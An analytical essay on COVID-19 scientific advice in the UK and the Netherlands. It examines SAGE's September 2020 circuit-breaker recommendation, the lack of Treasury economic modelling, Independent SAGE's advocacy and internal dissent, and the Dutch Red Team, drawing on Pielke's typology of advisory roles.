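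SAGE expected a single circuit-breaker to gain time and reduce infections to a level where contact tracing could be more effective, but not to prevent a serious second wave. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers who still wanted R below 1 had two broad choices. They could impose a circuit-breaker early, then follow it with longer-lasting measures or more circuit-breakers, announced in advance so that people could plan. Or they could wait and impose wider restrictions for longer, possibly including another national lockdown. He said SAGE was "inviting consideration" of the first.

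### The meeting of 20 September

Over the summer, Johnson had become sceptical about new restrictions, and he was interested in scientists who opposed them. Vallance, Whitty and Cummings suggested that he hear from some of them directly. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, five scientists joined a video call to discuss whether the government should intervene immediately and, if so, how.

Edmunds and McLean wanted fast action. In a note for the meeting, *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures*, Edmunds (2020) wrote that the response "needs to be fast and large" and that doing nothing would be disastrous. He blamed the spring deaths on the late lockdown and said the country should not repeat the mistake. This was open advocacy, but the note also included a graph comparing an immediate circuit-breaker, a circuit-breaker in two weeks, and no intervention.

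Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford, instead proposed protecting the vulnerable while people at low risk built up immunity. Her note is in the briefing pack, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published in 2023 as *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion*. She reasoned that society accepts some deaths from influenza without changing its way of life, so extraordinary measures needed a special justification. Gupta, too, was an open advocate, and because she stated this value judgement, Johnson could have rejected it without settling any dispute about immunity.

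The other two were Carl Heneghan, who directed Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's chief epidemiologist. Opponents of lockdowns often cited Sweden as a country that had managed without one. Tegnell said the government should intervene. He called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing, and described its work on contact tracing, restaurants, large gatherings and care homes.

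Vallance recalled that Gupta and Heneghan both said Covid was no worse than influenza and that the whole population should become infected. Gupta's note was more cautious, since it proposed tests to find out which disease was more dangerous. Vallance also recalled that both suggested some further intervention and that nobody argued against it.

Johnson (2023), in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, says that he was willing to be persuaded by the sceptics but that, when pressed, they "seemed to agree with SAGE's position". He came away with more confidence in SAGE's advice. Gupta emailed officials the next day to say that she had not been able to respond to Edmunds and McLean. Accounts of Johnson's part in the discussion differ. He remembers questioning the scientists closely, and Vallance remembers him asking some questions. McLean did not remember him "saying anything" in response to the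 advice, according to a news report of her evidence, *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

If Johnson's account is right, scientific disagreement does not explain why he rejected a circuit-breaker. He says he found SAGE's critics unconvincing and still wanted to give the Rule of 6 a chance to work. An email sent that evening, before SAGE had drawn up its shortlist, shows that the government was heading towards relatively mild measures and a 10pm curfew. In it, officials were asked for a "lead option" paper built around them.

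### What the minutes of 21 September said

SAGE met the next day. The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) state that a package of measures "will need to be adopted to reverse this exponential rise in cases". They then give a shortlist that "should be considered for immediate introduction":

- a circuit-breaker, to bring infections back to a low level
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on meeting other households indoors at home, except for members of a support bubble
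- closure of bars, restaurants, cafes, indoor gyms and personal services such as hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges, unless teaching in person was essential

The five items are parts of one plan, although their number and the word "considered", which leaves the decision to ministers, make the advice look like honest brokering. SAGE said with high confidence that single measures were unlikely to bring R below 1, so a minister who chose only one would be rejecting the advice. An honest broker would have compared whole packages, such as mild restrictions, a circuit-breaker now, and a longer lockdown later, and given the likely consequences of each. Edmunds's graph from the day before came closer to that than SAGE's minutes did, even though his note openly campaigned for one of the choices.

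The shortlist drew on a blunter paper, the UK government's *Summary of the effectiveness and harms of different non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), which SAGE endorsed subject to minor changes. In it, the scientists said that a package of measures "is required urgently". They said the circuit-breaker would bring infections down, and the other restrictions would then hold R at around 1 for months.

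SAGE's advice could be called arbitration, because the government had set the aim of keeping R below 1 and SAGE was telling it what that aim would require. If only a large package of measures would work, SAGE could not be blamed for saying so. But SAGE also chose the measures by balancing their effect on the epidemic against their social and health harms, which was partly a value judgement. The minutes do not record how much harm it was prepared to accept for a given fall in infections.

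The text is therefore best read as issue advocacy for a quick and broad response, though it leaves ministers some choice about the details. The Government Office for Science maintains that SAGE's role is not "to tell decision-makers what they should do". That is hard to reconcile with "will need to be adopted", and even more so with "required urgently". But SAGE gave its reasons and admitted that the evidence on individual measures was "generally weak", so it would be unfair to call the advice a disguised campaign.

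SAGE considered some harms as well as benefits. It warned in the minutes that all the measures would harm health and wellbeing and that many would affect the poorest most. The paper also considered social harms. Neither document assessed the economic costs. SAGE noted in the minutes that policymakers would need to consider an economic analysis alongside its own assessment, and that one was being prepared "under the auspices of the Chief Economist".

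### The missing economic advice

Ministers were supposed to weigh the two analyses against each other, relying mainly on the Treasury for the economic one. The second volume of Hallett's report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, shows that they received little economic analysis. The Treasury had no model of what a circuit-breaker would cost. A briefing paper for the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, advised him to "push back strongly" and called the proposal "catastrophic", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit-breaker.

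That omission matters because a large epidemic also harms businesses, as workers fall ill and frightened customers stay away. The cost of closing restaurants in September is hard to judge without comparing it with the cost of letting infections rise and perhaps closing them for longer in November.

Lombardelli, of the Treasury, told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns for reliable prediction, above all how people would behave. SAGE faced the same serious difficulty, but its scientists still gave rough estimates of how much each measure would change R, and warned against simply adding them together. The Treasury could have offered equally rough economic estimates for two or three scenarios. Instead, Johnson had numerical estimates of the effect on the epidemic but only verbal descriptions of the effect on the economy. As late as October he was writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS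 economic analysis".

Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but did not pursue it because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that this confidence was misplaced. It said the Treasury should plan to model the economic effects of a pandemic, including what would happen if the government did not act, and should bring in outside experts where it lacked the skills. Scotland and Wales had set up structures for economic advice, but the Inquiry found little substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations.

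Vallance was sure that economic arguments had influenced Johnson, and said that the Treasury and many Conservative backbenchers opposed further restrictions. Johnson was entitled to give the economy more weight than SAGE's scientists would have. But he had no good estimate of whether imposing the lockdown or rejecting it would damage the economy more.

### Curfew, tiers and publication

On 21 September, the day SAGE drew up its shortlist, Vallance and Whitty gave a televised press conference without a minister. Downing Street's communications team had arranged it, and Vallance understood that its purpose was to prepare the public for measures that would follow. He showed that if infections kept doubling every seven days, there would be about 50,000 cases a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day a month later. Whitty also described the economic and social damage that restrictions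 could do. They took no questions because they expected to be asked about policy.

Critics accused them of alarmism, although Vallance had said that the graph was not a prediction. Deaths averaged 443 a day in mid-November, so the graph had not overstated the number of deaths to come. That does not prove that infections had doubled every week, and on 1 October SAGE estimated that they were doubling every 8 to 14 days.

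The measures that followed were much weaker than SAGE's package. Johnson urged people to work from home, which was one of the least costly measures on the shortlist and, according to The Week's *Revealed*, the only one he adopted nationally. From 24 September pubs and restaurants had to close at 10pm. SAGE could not predict the curfew's effect but did not think it would stop the epidemic, and survey data in October showed no significant effect on how many contacts people had.

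On 12 October Johnson announced a three-tier system, with tighter restrictions where infections were higher. AOL's *Circuit-breaker at top of Sage shortlist three weeks ago* (2020) reported that the minutes of SAGE's 21 September meeting came out hours later. The BBC's *Covid* story said the experts had called an immediate circuit-breaker the best way to control cases. The minutes list the circuit-breaker first but do not call it the best way. Robert Jenrick, the communities secretary, replied that the government had taken "robust action" that balanced the effect on the economy.

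Some people suspected that officials had rushed out the minutes to strengthen the case for a lockdown. Vallance denied knowing of any such attempt. He said the press conference had used data from that meeting, which made publication more urgent under statistical guidelines. He added that the minutes of 17 September would have supported the case equally well, yet they did not appear until 30 October. This is a good answer to the charge of haste, but the delay is harder to defend. SAGE normally published within two weeks unless ministers were still considering the policy or national security was at risk. Outside experts could not read the advice during the three weeks when it was most useful to know what ministers were rejecting.

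### Neutrality, independence and the worst case

In *Science and policy in extremis, part 2*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2021) distinguishes two qualities that people often expect of scientific advice, neutrality and independence. Advice is neutral if it avoids contested value judgements, such as how much money a government should spend to save one life. It is independent if political actors, such as ministers, do not constrain or influence it. Scientists under no political pressure can still give advice shaped by their own values, and a committee can avoid value judgements while working from assumptions that a minister has imposed.

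Birch doubts that advice is ever completely neutral or independent. He thinks advisers can reasonably make value judgements in an emergency, provided they tell policymakers about them. He says SAGE made a hidden one in February 2020, when it described the measures needed to keep the virus out as "draconian". He also accepts some political input, since ministers have to ask questions and say which policies they might use. But he would hold part of each meeting without political advisers, because scientists may be reluctant to voice doubts in front of people who could use those doubts to justify delay.

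His strongest evidence of political influence concerns the reasonable worst case that the government used to plan for the autumn. The version used before the first lockdown assumed that the government would do nothing. In the new version, infections doubled in August and again in early September, but then restrictions brought R to about 1 and held infections steady until the end of October. The supposed worst case thus assumed that the government would act in time and that its measures would work.

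Birch infers from two sources that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office, asked for the optimistic assumptions. On 16 September SAGE's modellers wrote that the reasonable worst-case scenario "agreed with ministers" had assumed action in mid-September. On 3 November Vallance told a parliamentary committee that the modellers worked from what the secretariat saw as a reasonable worst case.

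The evidence for a request is stronger than the evidence for pressure. Birch acknowledges that the documents do not show which ministers were involved or what they did. The secretariat also routinely commissioned work. McLean told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she often asked officials why they wanted something and helped them reword the question. Planning around the measures a government expects to take could have an innocent reason, but calling the result a worst case was misleading.

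Johnson had at least been told about the assumption. In a paper for the meeting of 20 September, McLean wrote that the government had planned for stable infections until the end of October, and that infections would exceed the planned level within days without "immediate, decisive action". By 8 October, infections and hospital admissions in England were above the planning levels. The contact tracing service had planned for the same scenario, and McLean had warned that the service would not work effectively in a large second wave.

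### Would a circuit-breaker have prevented the November lockdown?

At the end of October the government decided on a second national lockdown for England, which began on 5 November. It publicly justified the decision in part with draft worst-case scenarios, which were not forecasts. When events did not match the scenarios, the press and some politicians blamed the modellers.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that a circuit-breaker in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown. It is less sure that the lockdown was avoidable. Its summary describes the lockdown as "possibly" avoidable, and Hallett, in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, says only that it "might conceivably" have been.

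Her caution fits SAGE's modelling. A four-week delay would have moved the early November crisis to early December if nothing else had changed. The *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020), from 24 September, said that further measures would be needed if the existing ones failed to bring R below 1. Northern Ireland's experience also suggests that short lockdowns need further measures after them. It began a circuit-breaker on 16 October, and when restrictions lapsed for a week, cases rose by 25%, according to the Inquiry summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Scotland avoided a nationwide autumn lockdown by quickly imposing strict local measures.

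Vallance did not believe that a single circuit-breaker would have prevented the second lockdown. He said repeated circuit-breakers could in theory have controlled the virus until vaccines arrived, but only alongside a highly effective system for testing, contact tracing and isolation. According to the paper SAGE endorsed on 21 September, the existing system was probably having only a marginal effect on transmission.

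## Independent SAGE

By September 2020, when SAGE endorsed that bleak assessment of contact tracing, Independent SAGE had spent four months calling for a different system. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, had set up this group of scientists outside government in May 2020. He wanted to show the public how scientists arrive at their advice and to change government policy. These aims conflicted, because showing how scientists reason means showing where they disagree, and it is easier to campaign for a policy when everyone agrees.

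### Why King set it up

King gave his reasons in an interview with *Science*, published online by the Pulitzer Center as *U.K. Government Should Not Keep Scientific Advice Secret, Former Chief Adviser Says* (2020). Ministers claimed to be following scientific advice, but the public could not read it and so could not judge whether they were. King had drawn this lesson from BSE, or mad cow disease, which spread from British cattle to people. In his account, ministers who wanted to sell British beef had told scientists what to say. The inquiry into the crisis concluded that government science advisers should be free to make their advice public. King decided to act after newspapers revealed in late April 2020 that Cummings had been attending SAGE's meetings.

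Besides objecting to the secrecy, King said that "a dissatisfaction with the way the government has responded" lay behind the project. He thought that Greece, New Zealand and South Korea had done better because they followed the World Health Organization's guidance closely, and he wondered whether British scientists had been too arrogant to do the same.

The group first met on 4 May and streamed the two-and-a-half-hour discussion on YouTube. King told *Science* that he wanted viewers to watch scientists disagree and then reach a consensus. He promised the government "robust, unbiased advice", according to Research Professional News' *‘Independent Sage’ aims to show scientists can provide advice*.

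### Members, meetings and money

Independent SAGE began with about a dozen members, from fields including public health, virology, intensive care, mathematics and health psychology. Some also served on official advisory groups. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, sat on SPI-B, and Kamlesh Khunti, a professor of primary care at Leicester, was a member of SAGE. *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, a feature by Laurie Clarke in the medical journal BMJ in October 2021, found that six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural advisory group also belonged to SPI-B.

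Members met online every Thursday evening and chose their topics by consensus. They responded to events such as the start of a school term, and to concerns raised by trade unions, patients, local officials and MPs. They often wrote reports with the people a policy would affect. The National Education Union contributed to work on schools, and city mayors to work on contact tracing. These partners knew how a policy would work in practice, but they also had their own interests. A teachers' union, for example, knows more than a modeller about crowded classrooms, but it also represents the teachers who work in them.

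In late June 2020, when the government stopped its daily press conferences, the group began holding public briefings on Fridays. A member presented the latest data, often followed by a new report or a guest speaker. Journalists and the public asked questions in the second half.

Independent SAGE chose nearly all its own questions, so from the beginning it did more than arbitrate. Its members said that SAGE, by contrast, could only answer the government's questions. That overstates the difference, because SPI-M-O's modellers also presented work that nobody had commissioned.

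The scientists worked unpaid. According to Independent SAGE's *About* page, The Citizens, a founding partner, ran its website, social media and briefings and handled press enquiries. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr had founded The Citizens in 2019 as an activist organisation. Clarke reported that The Citizens raised more than £40,000 for Independent SAGE from 1,600 donors. The Citizens also had its own grants, including $450,000 from Luminate, the philanthropic investment company of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Independent SAGE and The Citizens both say that The Citizens had no influence over the scientists' advice.

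Independent SAGE held its last briefing in December 2023, having produced 62 reports, 50 short statements and 139 briefings. It has not formally disbanded, and members still write a newsletter.

### Suppressing the virus

The group published its first report on 12 May 2020. HuffPost UK's *Boris Johnson's Coronavirus Strategy 'Will Lead To Local Epidemics And Further Lockdowns'* quoted the group's complaint of "ambivalence in the government's strategic response". Independent SAGE's *Overall Strategy Recommendations To The Government* proposed suppression as the remedy, which the group defined as making sure that new cases fell every week.

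The main factual claim was a forecast that if the country left lockdown too soon, or without a way to keep the virus from spreading afterwards, more people would die and another lockdown would be necessary. England locked down again in November, which fits the forecast but does not show that a slower exit from the first lockdown would have prevented the second.

Independent SAGE's values were easy to find. The group wrote that suppression must be the government's "number one priority", which ranks suppression above every other goal. It called education a human right and wanted people from ethnic minorities and poorer communities to have a say in policy.

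Some of Independent SAGE's 19 recommendations were close to the science, such as quarantine for 14 days instead of 7, and contact tracing run by local public health teams. The group also wanted the government to expand social security and suspend any plans to reduce the number of hospital beds. Scientists can find out whether people break quarantine because they cannot afford to stay at home, but they have to bring in their own views about fairness to tell a government how generous its welfare system should be.

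The report was open issue advocacy, since any reader could see that the group wanted a particular set of policies. But the group should have explained more about its recommendation of Dynamic Causal Modelling, a technique that one of its own members, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, had pioneered. The list of members described Friston as developing a COVID-19 model, but readers had to work out for themselves that the recommended technique was his.

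### Reopening schools

Ten days later the group turned to the government's plan to start reopening schools on 1 June. Independent SAGE released its report as a "draft document for public discussion" and worked on the consultation with the BMJ and Mumsnet, an online forum for parents.

In the final version, members estimated that waiting another two weeks might halve children's risk of infection. The delay would also give the government time to set up working testing and contact tracing in every area. Members accepted that closures were harming children but still recommended waiting.

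The estimate was a factual claim that other modellers could check. Whether halving the risk justified two more weeks without school was a value judgement. Halving it may be worth a good deal of lost schooling if the risk was large to begin with, but perhaps not if it was tiny. Parents might also reasonably disagree, depending on whether their child was struggling at home or lived with a grandparent.

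This was closer to honest brokering than the first report. The group compared two dates, explained the benefits of the later one, and asked for comments before it finished. A full honest broker would have added options, such as opening only in areas with few cases, and would have left out the recommendation.

### Eliminating the virus

On 7 July, Independent SAGE called on the government to "fundamentally change its approach", according to Research Professional News' *Independent Sage calls for strategic objective of eliminating the virus*. The group no longer wanted only to suppress the virus but to eliminate it from the UK, a policy known as zero COVID.

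Independent SAGE's *A Better Way To Go* makes factual claims about the present and the future. It says that Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland already had very few cases and deaths and were well placed to achieve elimination, and that the UK could lift all social distancing and fully reopen schools and businesses if it achieved elimination. It also makes the value judgement that many thousands of further deaths over the next nine months would be "unacceptable", and recommends elimination across Britain and Ireland.

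Basing a policy on the value judgement requires an estimate of the harm that pursuing elimination would cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Independent SAGE Report 7 on elimination*, Mark Woolhouse, who had also criticised SAGE's reliance on consensus, called the aim worthy but extremely ambitious. He asked how long elimination would take and how much extra damage the longer lockdown would do, and said the report answered neither question.

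Other scientists doubted that the UK could stay free of the virus. Kathleen O'Reilly of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine pointed out that the UK had eliminated polio and measles with vaccines, but nobody yet had a proven vaccine for COVID-19. Keith Neal of the University of Nottingham argued that a country dependent on lorries for food could not quarantine every driver. Whitty also expected elimination to be very difficult, and Devlin (2020) reported in *Coronavirus* that members of the group criticised him for it.

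Members partly answered the question of costs by rejecting the idea that a government must choose between health and the economy. They cited evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic that the places which did most to control the disease also did best economically in the long run, and pointed to countries such as New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea. This evidence supports acting early and firmly, but a minister in July 2020 could not have used it to work out how many more weeks of restrictions England would need, because most of those countries had controlled the virus before it spread as widely as it had in England.

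The arrival of vaccines that December strengthened the case for keeping infections low until then, although nobody could have relied on it in July. It strengthened the case for elimination less, because a country waiting for a vaccine gets most of the benefit by keeping cases very low and may not need to take the last and hardest step of reducing them to zero.

The group wrote in its report that the new objective should be "informed by science and debated in public", which left room for people to reject it. Later that month it wrote an open letter to Whitty, which East Devon Watch's *A Better Way to Go* (2020) reproduces in part, listing the measures it wanted, including limits on travel within Britain and Ireland. There the group said its advice was based on "the best scientific understanding of the pandemic", which made a minister who thought elimination would cost too much appear to be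 rejecting the science.

### Advocates who also answered questions

Looking back in 2022, members described themselves as issue advocates in Pielke's sense. They said their goal had been to reduce infections with as few restrictions as possible while protecting people with the fewest resources. For example, they preferred improving ventilation in public buildings to closing them, and they wanted financial support for anyone who had to isolate. Their description is right, because they chose this goal themselves and argued for policies that would serve it.

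The group also sometimes acted as a science arbiter for the public, as when members explained the week's data and answered factual questions at the Friday briefings. They did something similar in early 2021, after the government's controversial decision to lengthen the gap between vaccine doses so that more people could have a first dose quickly. Members examined the evidence and agreed with the government, even though they had spent months attacking its policies.

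Independent SAGE acted as an honest broker much less often. The reports on suppression and elimination each presented a single strategy, and by July 2021 the group was clearly not neutral. When Johnson announced the end of most restrictions in England, it called the decision "reckless and mistaken".

The group's members could defend their advocacy more easily than the way they described it at the time. King had promised "unbiased advice", and they accepted the advocate's role only much later. They also wrote in 2022 that they should have explained their aims more often, for instance by beginning a recommendation with "in order to keep schools open". That phrase serves the same purpose as the "if" that Pielke finds missing from claims about the 2030 climate target. It would have let a listener accept the science while questioning the goal.

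### Shadow science advice

Pielke, in *Shadow Science Advice*, describes Independent SAGE as an example of shadow science advice, which experts organise outside official channels to challenge or supplement official advice. He takes the word "shadow" from Britain's shadow cabinet, the opposition politicians who scrutinise the government and offer an alternative to it. The opposition is supposed to be loyal, fighting the government's policies while sharing its commitment to the public interest. Pielke thinks shadow science advice is common and legitimate, but says experts have given little thought to how they should provide it, and he suggests three rules.

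1. Shadow advisers should not delegitimise official advisers or the institutions they work for. A public health agency cannot respond well to an epidemic if nobody trusts it.
2. They should make their roles and responsibilities clear, so that the public knows who they are and what they are trying to do.
3. People should consistently evaluate what shadow advice contributes to policy and politics. Pielke calls it a myth that shadow advisers can be "independent" or "unbiased". They are experts with policy preferences who have organised to influence a decision.

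Pielke's main charge against Independent SAGE falls under the second rule. The group's tagline was "following the science", yet it campaigned for the policies it preferred. Pielke considers the campaigning legitimate but sees the tagline as stealth advocacy, because it hides values behind science. He prefers the approach of the Dutch Red Team, which explained itself in terms of policy disagreements.

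The charge is fair about the tagline and the letter to Whitty. It is less convincing about the reports, where words like "unacceptable" and "priority" make the values hard to miss. The tagline may have begun as a jab at ministers, since Cadwalladr said the project's purpose was to challenge their claim to be following the science. But the group was repeating a misleading slogan and could not count on everyone noticing the irony.

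The name caused trouble too. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, referred to SAGE when she meant Independent SAGE's report on schools. Members of the group had to correct broadcasters who introduced them as SAGE scientists. Ian Boyd, who served on SAGE, told Clarke that the name "almost certainly created confusion" and that the organisers had used it to stir up unnecessary friction. James Wilsdon, who studies research policy at the University of Sheffield, thought it made the group seem more authoritative than it was. Members later acknowledged the risk of confusion.

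Independent SAGE has a better record on the first rule. Christina Pagel, a mathematician in the group, said in October 2020 that its advice very rarely differed from SAGE's, and members later wrote that they could not recall any fundamental disagreement. They mostly attacked ministers, often for ignoring SAGE. Still, calling one group independent implies that the other is not. Gavin Morgan, an educational psychologist on SPI-B, told Clarke he felt the group was almost challenging his colleagues' professionalism.

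In 2021 The Citizens, an activist organisation, posted a promotional video for Independent SAGE with doctored footage suggesting that Johnson, Whitty and Vallance had nothing to say about the pandemic. It removed the video after a backlash. In July it tweeted a list of members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, asked whether they all believed long COVID was "in the mind", and invited people to tag them. One senior scientist anonymously called this an invitation to harassment. The Citizens replied that critics had wilfully misread the tweet. Independent SAGE's scientists may have had no part in either post, but they had let The Citizens run their publicity, and the public could hardly be expected to tell the two groups apart.

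### "A unified voice"

Clarke's most damaging evidence concerns how the group handled disagreement among its members. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health at Newcastle University, had been a member from the beginning. She thought the evidence too weak to justify a law on face coverings in July 2020, and she questioned mass testing and the scientific basis for zero COVID. She declined to endorse the reports on masks and testing and asked to add a note explaining why, but other members objected.

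On 24 September 2020 Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later chaired the group, wrote in an email that its members were "generally similar-minded experts wanting to rapidly impact" government policy, and that minority reports would "significantly reduce our impact". Gabriel Scally, a public health physician, agreed that their influence depended on "a unified voice". The group did not renew Pollock's membership that month.

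SAGE also left minority opinions out of its minutes, so Independent SAGE was not unusually intolerant of dissent. But SAGE's defenders wanted to save ministers from having to choose between rival experts, whereas Pillay was concerned with influence. His group was also speaking to the public, who had no private briefing on the range of opinion, and King had streamed the first meeting so that people could watch scientists argue.

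Pillay told Clarke that he had once agreed with scientists who leave policy to politicians, but the pandemic had changed his mind. He said the response to COVID-19 had been so political that "science has had to become political". David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, held the view Pillay had given up. He said scientists can assess some of the harms and benefits of different actions, but cannot conclude what people should do unless the answer is "barn-door obvious".

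Critics also accused the group of alarmism. In July 2021 some of its members signed a letter in *The Lancet* that cited the health secretary's warning of 100,000 new cases a day if restrictions ended. Clarke reports that cases peaked at around 45,000. The group replied that people had been more cautious than the rules required, and that infections and deaths were still much higher than in most neighbouring countries. The forecast came from a minister, so it is weak evidence against the scientists. The emails are much stronger evidence because they show that members put influence ahead of telling the public about a disagreement.

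### What the group added

Defenders of Independent SAGE can fairly begin with its openness. When the group published its first report, SAGE's minutes were still secret. Anyone could read Independent SAGE's recommendations, watch its scientists explain them and put questions to them every week. People who disliked its policies knew exactly what to oppose. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, praised "the openness of the process" and said the group had set a new standard.

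Independent SAGE also brought in expertise that SAGE was short of. Members argued that official advice relied too little on public health specialists, who would have asked how a policy would work for the people carrying it out. For example, they said modellers did not realise that some care home staff worked in several homes and could carry the virus between them. A model that treats each home as separate will underestimate how quickly the virus spreads.

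The group made its strongest case on contact tracing. Its June 2020 report, written with help from local public health directors and primary care teams, recommended building on local services that already traced contacts for sexually transmitted infections and tuberculosis, and giving people food, money and somewhere to stay while they isolated. The government instead relied largely on private contractors and call centres. A SAGE paper of September 2020 found that the national system was having little effect, which supports the group's criticism but does not prove that the alternative would have worked. Neal pointed out that a quarter of people who tested positive did not answer the phone, and doubted they would answer a local caller either.

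The group could have made these contributions without pretending to be neutral. For example, it could have published the same report on contact tracing under a different name, with its aims stated at the top and a note from anyone who disagreed.

### Effect on openness and policy

The government named most of SAGE's participants on the day Independent SAGE first met, though the timing alone does not show that the group prompted the disclosure. King took it as a sign that ministers were sensitive to criticism, while Pillay told Clarke that he would not claim the group had influenced the date. Even Pollock, who had left on bad terms, said the group had achieved a lot on the publication of SAGE's membership and minutes.

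Independent SAGE can take only limited credit, because Vallance had already pressed for publication and SAGE's first papers came out more than six weeks before the group met. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication too. The group probably had more effect on the minutes, which the government released on 29 May. Ten days earlier one of its members, Anthony Costello (2020), had called in *The Sage advice must be published now* for SAGE's advice to be made public. But newspapers and other scientists were pressing for the same thing, and nobody has shown whose pressure mattered most.

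The Inquiry otherwise mentions Independent SAGE only briefly, describing it as one of the most visible commentators among the outside experts whom ministers could have used to challenge official advice. Clarke's figures support that description. By October 2021 the group had more than 85,000 media citations and 160,000 Twitter followers, and its briefings usually drew 10,000 to 20,000 viewers on catch-up. These figures indicate the group's reach, but not whether any minister changed course.

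There is little evidence that Independent SAGE influenced the UK government. Ministers never publicly considered zero COVID, and in July 2021 they lifted restrictions over the group's objections. In autumn 2020 the group did not call for a circuit-breaker until SAGE had recommended one. Independent SAGE's members concluded that their effect on Westminster was at best indirect.

They said that many schools had used their report to delay reopening, and that local councils and the devolved governments had been more receptive than Westminster. The chair of the Northern Ireland Assembly's health committee, in an endorsement published by Independent SAGE, said that the committee had learnt much from its members. This is good evidence of contact with politicians, though a group chooses which endorsements to publish. An all-party group of MPs and peers also backed zero COVID for England. March for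 Change's *Zero-Covid Recommendations* sets out the group's target of no more than one new case per million people per day in each region. Their plan included a system to "Find, Test, Trace, Isolate and Support", the same five steps as Independent SAGE's, which suggests that the politicians had at least been listening.

The largest claim is that Independent SAGE helped bring about the strict lockdown of early 2021. Wilsdon told Clarke that a stronger argument for lockdown could have shifted the whole debate towards it. This is possible, but he offered it as an argument someone could make, and the group had been making its case for months without success. The rapid spread of the Alpha variant that winter is a simpler explanation for the lockdown.

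## Advisers and outside critics in four other countries

Independent SAGE seldom disagreed with SAGE about what the UK should do. In the Netherlands, the best-known outside critics campaigned for about six months to replace the strategy that the official advisers supported. Sweden, Germany and the United States divided the work between experts and politicians in other ways, not all of which fit Pielke's four roles.

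### The Netherlands: an official team and an opposing one

The Dutch counterpart of SAGE is the Outbreak Management Team (OMT). RIVM, the national public health institute, convenes it. The chair invites experts suited to the disease and the situation, according to RIVM's *Reasons to convene an OMT*. The OMT meets in confidence. A committee of officials then considers whether its advice is workable, ministers decide, and the public sees the advice only afterwards. In 2020 the chair was Jaap van Dissel, who also directed RIVM's centre for infectious disease control.

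On 16 March 2020 Van Dissel presented three strategies to senior officials: let the virus rage, let it spread under control, or impose a total lockdown. He later explained them under oath to an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2026). He said that letting the virus rage would have sent far too many people to hospital at once, and that a total lockdown would have meant trying to freeze all contact between people, with enormous harm to society. Controlled spread covered everything in between. He also said that his team gave advice and politicians made the decisions.

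The list of three options was less useful than it seems, even though it set out the consequences of each, as an honest broker would. Van Dissel thought the first option was impossible and that society could not keep up the effort of driving infections to zero, which left officials with only the middle option. That option covered everything from holding infections just below the level at which hospitals fail to holding them very low, where far fewer people would fall ill. An honest broker would have divided it into several options, because the real decision for ministers was how low to keep infections.

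Some evidence also suggests that the advisers or officials preferred one strategy. Members of the inquiry read out emails in which Jacco Wallinga, who led RIVM's modelling, said it was best to let infections run as high as the health service could bear. A note of the 16 March meeting recorded a preference for controlled spread, on the assumption that the country could open 2,000 intensive care beds. Van Dissel denied preferring this and said the discussion was one of dozens like it. He did blame himself for the prominence of herd immunity in the prime minister's speech that evening. By the end of the first wave, only about 5% of the population had caught the virus.

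The Red Team began with a letter that four experts sent to the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, on 22 July 2020. They thought the government had never made clear whether it wanted to contain the virus or only soften its effects, and they wanted containment, with R kept permanently below 1. A briefing note from the health ministry (VWS), *toelichting op adviezen Red Team*, described the group as people who had happened to find each other on Twitter, most of them number-crunchers with no earlier experience of public health.

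In business and the military, a red team attacks a plan to help the people who made it find its weaknesses. The Dutch group said it would provide such opposition because the government had failed to organise any. In a statement that Pielke quotes approvingly, it described itself as "a voluntary and unofficial group that offers noncommittal opposition". One of its founders, the field epidemiologist Amrish Baidjoe, said it aimed to ask questions and not to undermine official sources, according to DutchNews.nl's *Alternative voices* (2020).

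VWS's *Advies Red Team* (2020) summarises the group's advice of 22 October 2020, which went well beyond asking questions and called for containment in place of the government's strategy. The group wanted ministers to act on infection figures, because hospital figures lagged two to four weeks behind. It also rejected shielding the vulnerable as the main defence, because it considered isolating large parts of the population for a long time impractical and unethical. NL Times' *Independent experts call for strict, shorter lockdown* (2020) reported its warning of a "yo-yo effect", in which the country would repeatedly gain and lose freedoms. This was issue advocacy, and mostly open, since the group named its strategy and gave an ethical reason for it.

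Nobody was obliged to answer the Red Team, as somebody would be if it had worked inside an organisation. The health committee of the Tweede Kamer (2020) heard two of its members on 30 September, but the OMT kept its distance. The group had written to the OMT on 31 August 2020 asking to talk directly, so that it would not have to argue through the media. Baidjoe gave his account under oath in June 2026, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2026). He said that the call, when it took place, was a courtesy, and that Van Dissel advised the group to keep giving its views in public. The inquiry had also found complaints from the official side that the Red Team worked too much through the press. Baidjoe was not on the call himself, but if his account is right, the OMT was complaining about something its own chair had recommended.

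The outsiders might have been useful to the OMT. A member of the inquiry told Baidjoe that RIVM had studied what would have happened if the government had intervened later, but had not studied earlier intervention, despite requests from parliament. An earlier witness had called that question too hypothetical. Baidjoe, who had worked at Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, replied that it was complex but that modellers could certainly study it. An option can go unexamined without anyone suppressing it, as also happened when British modellers neglected lockdowns.

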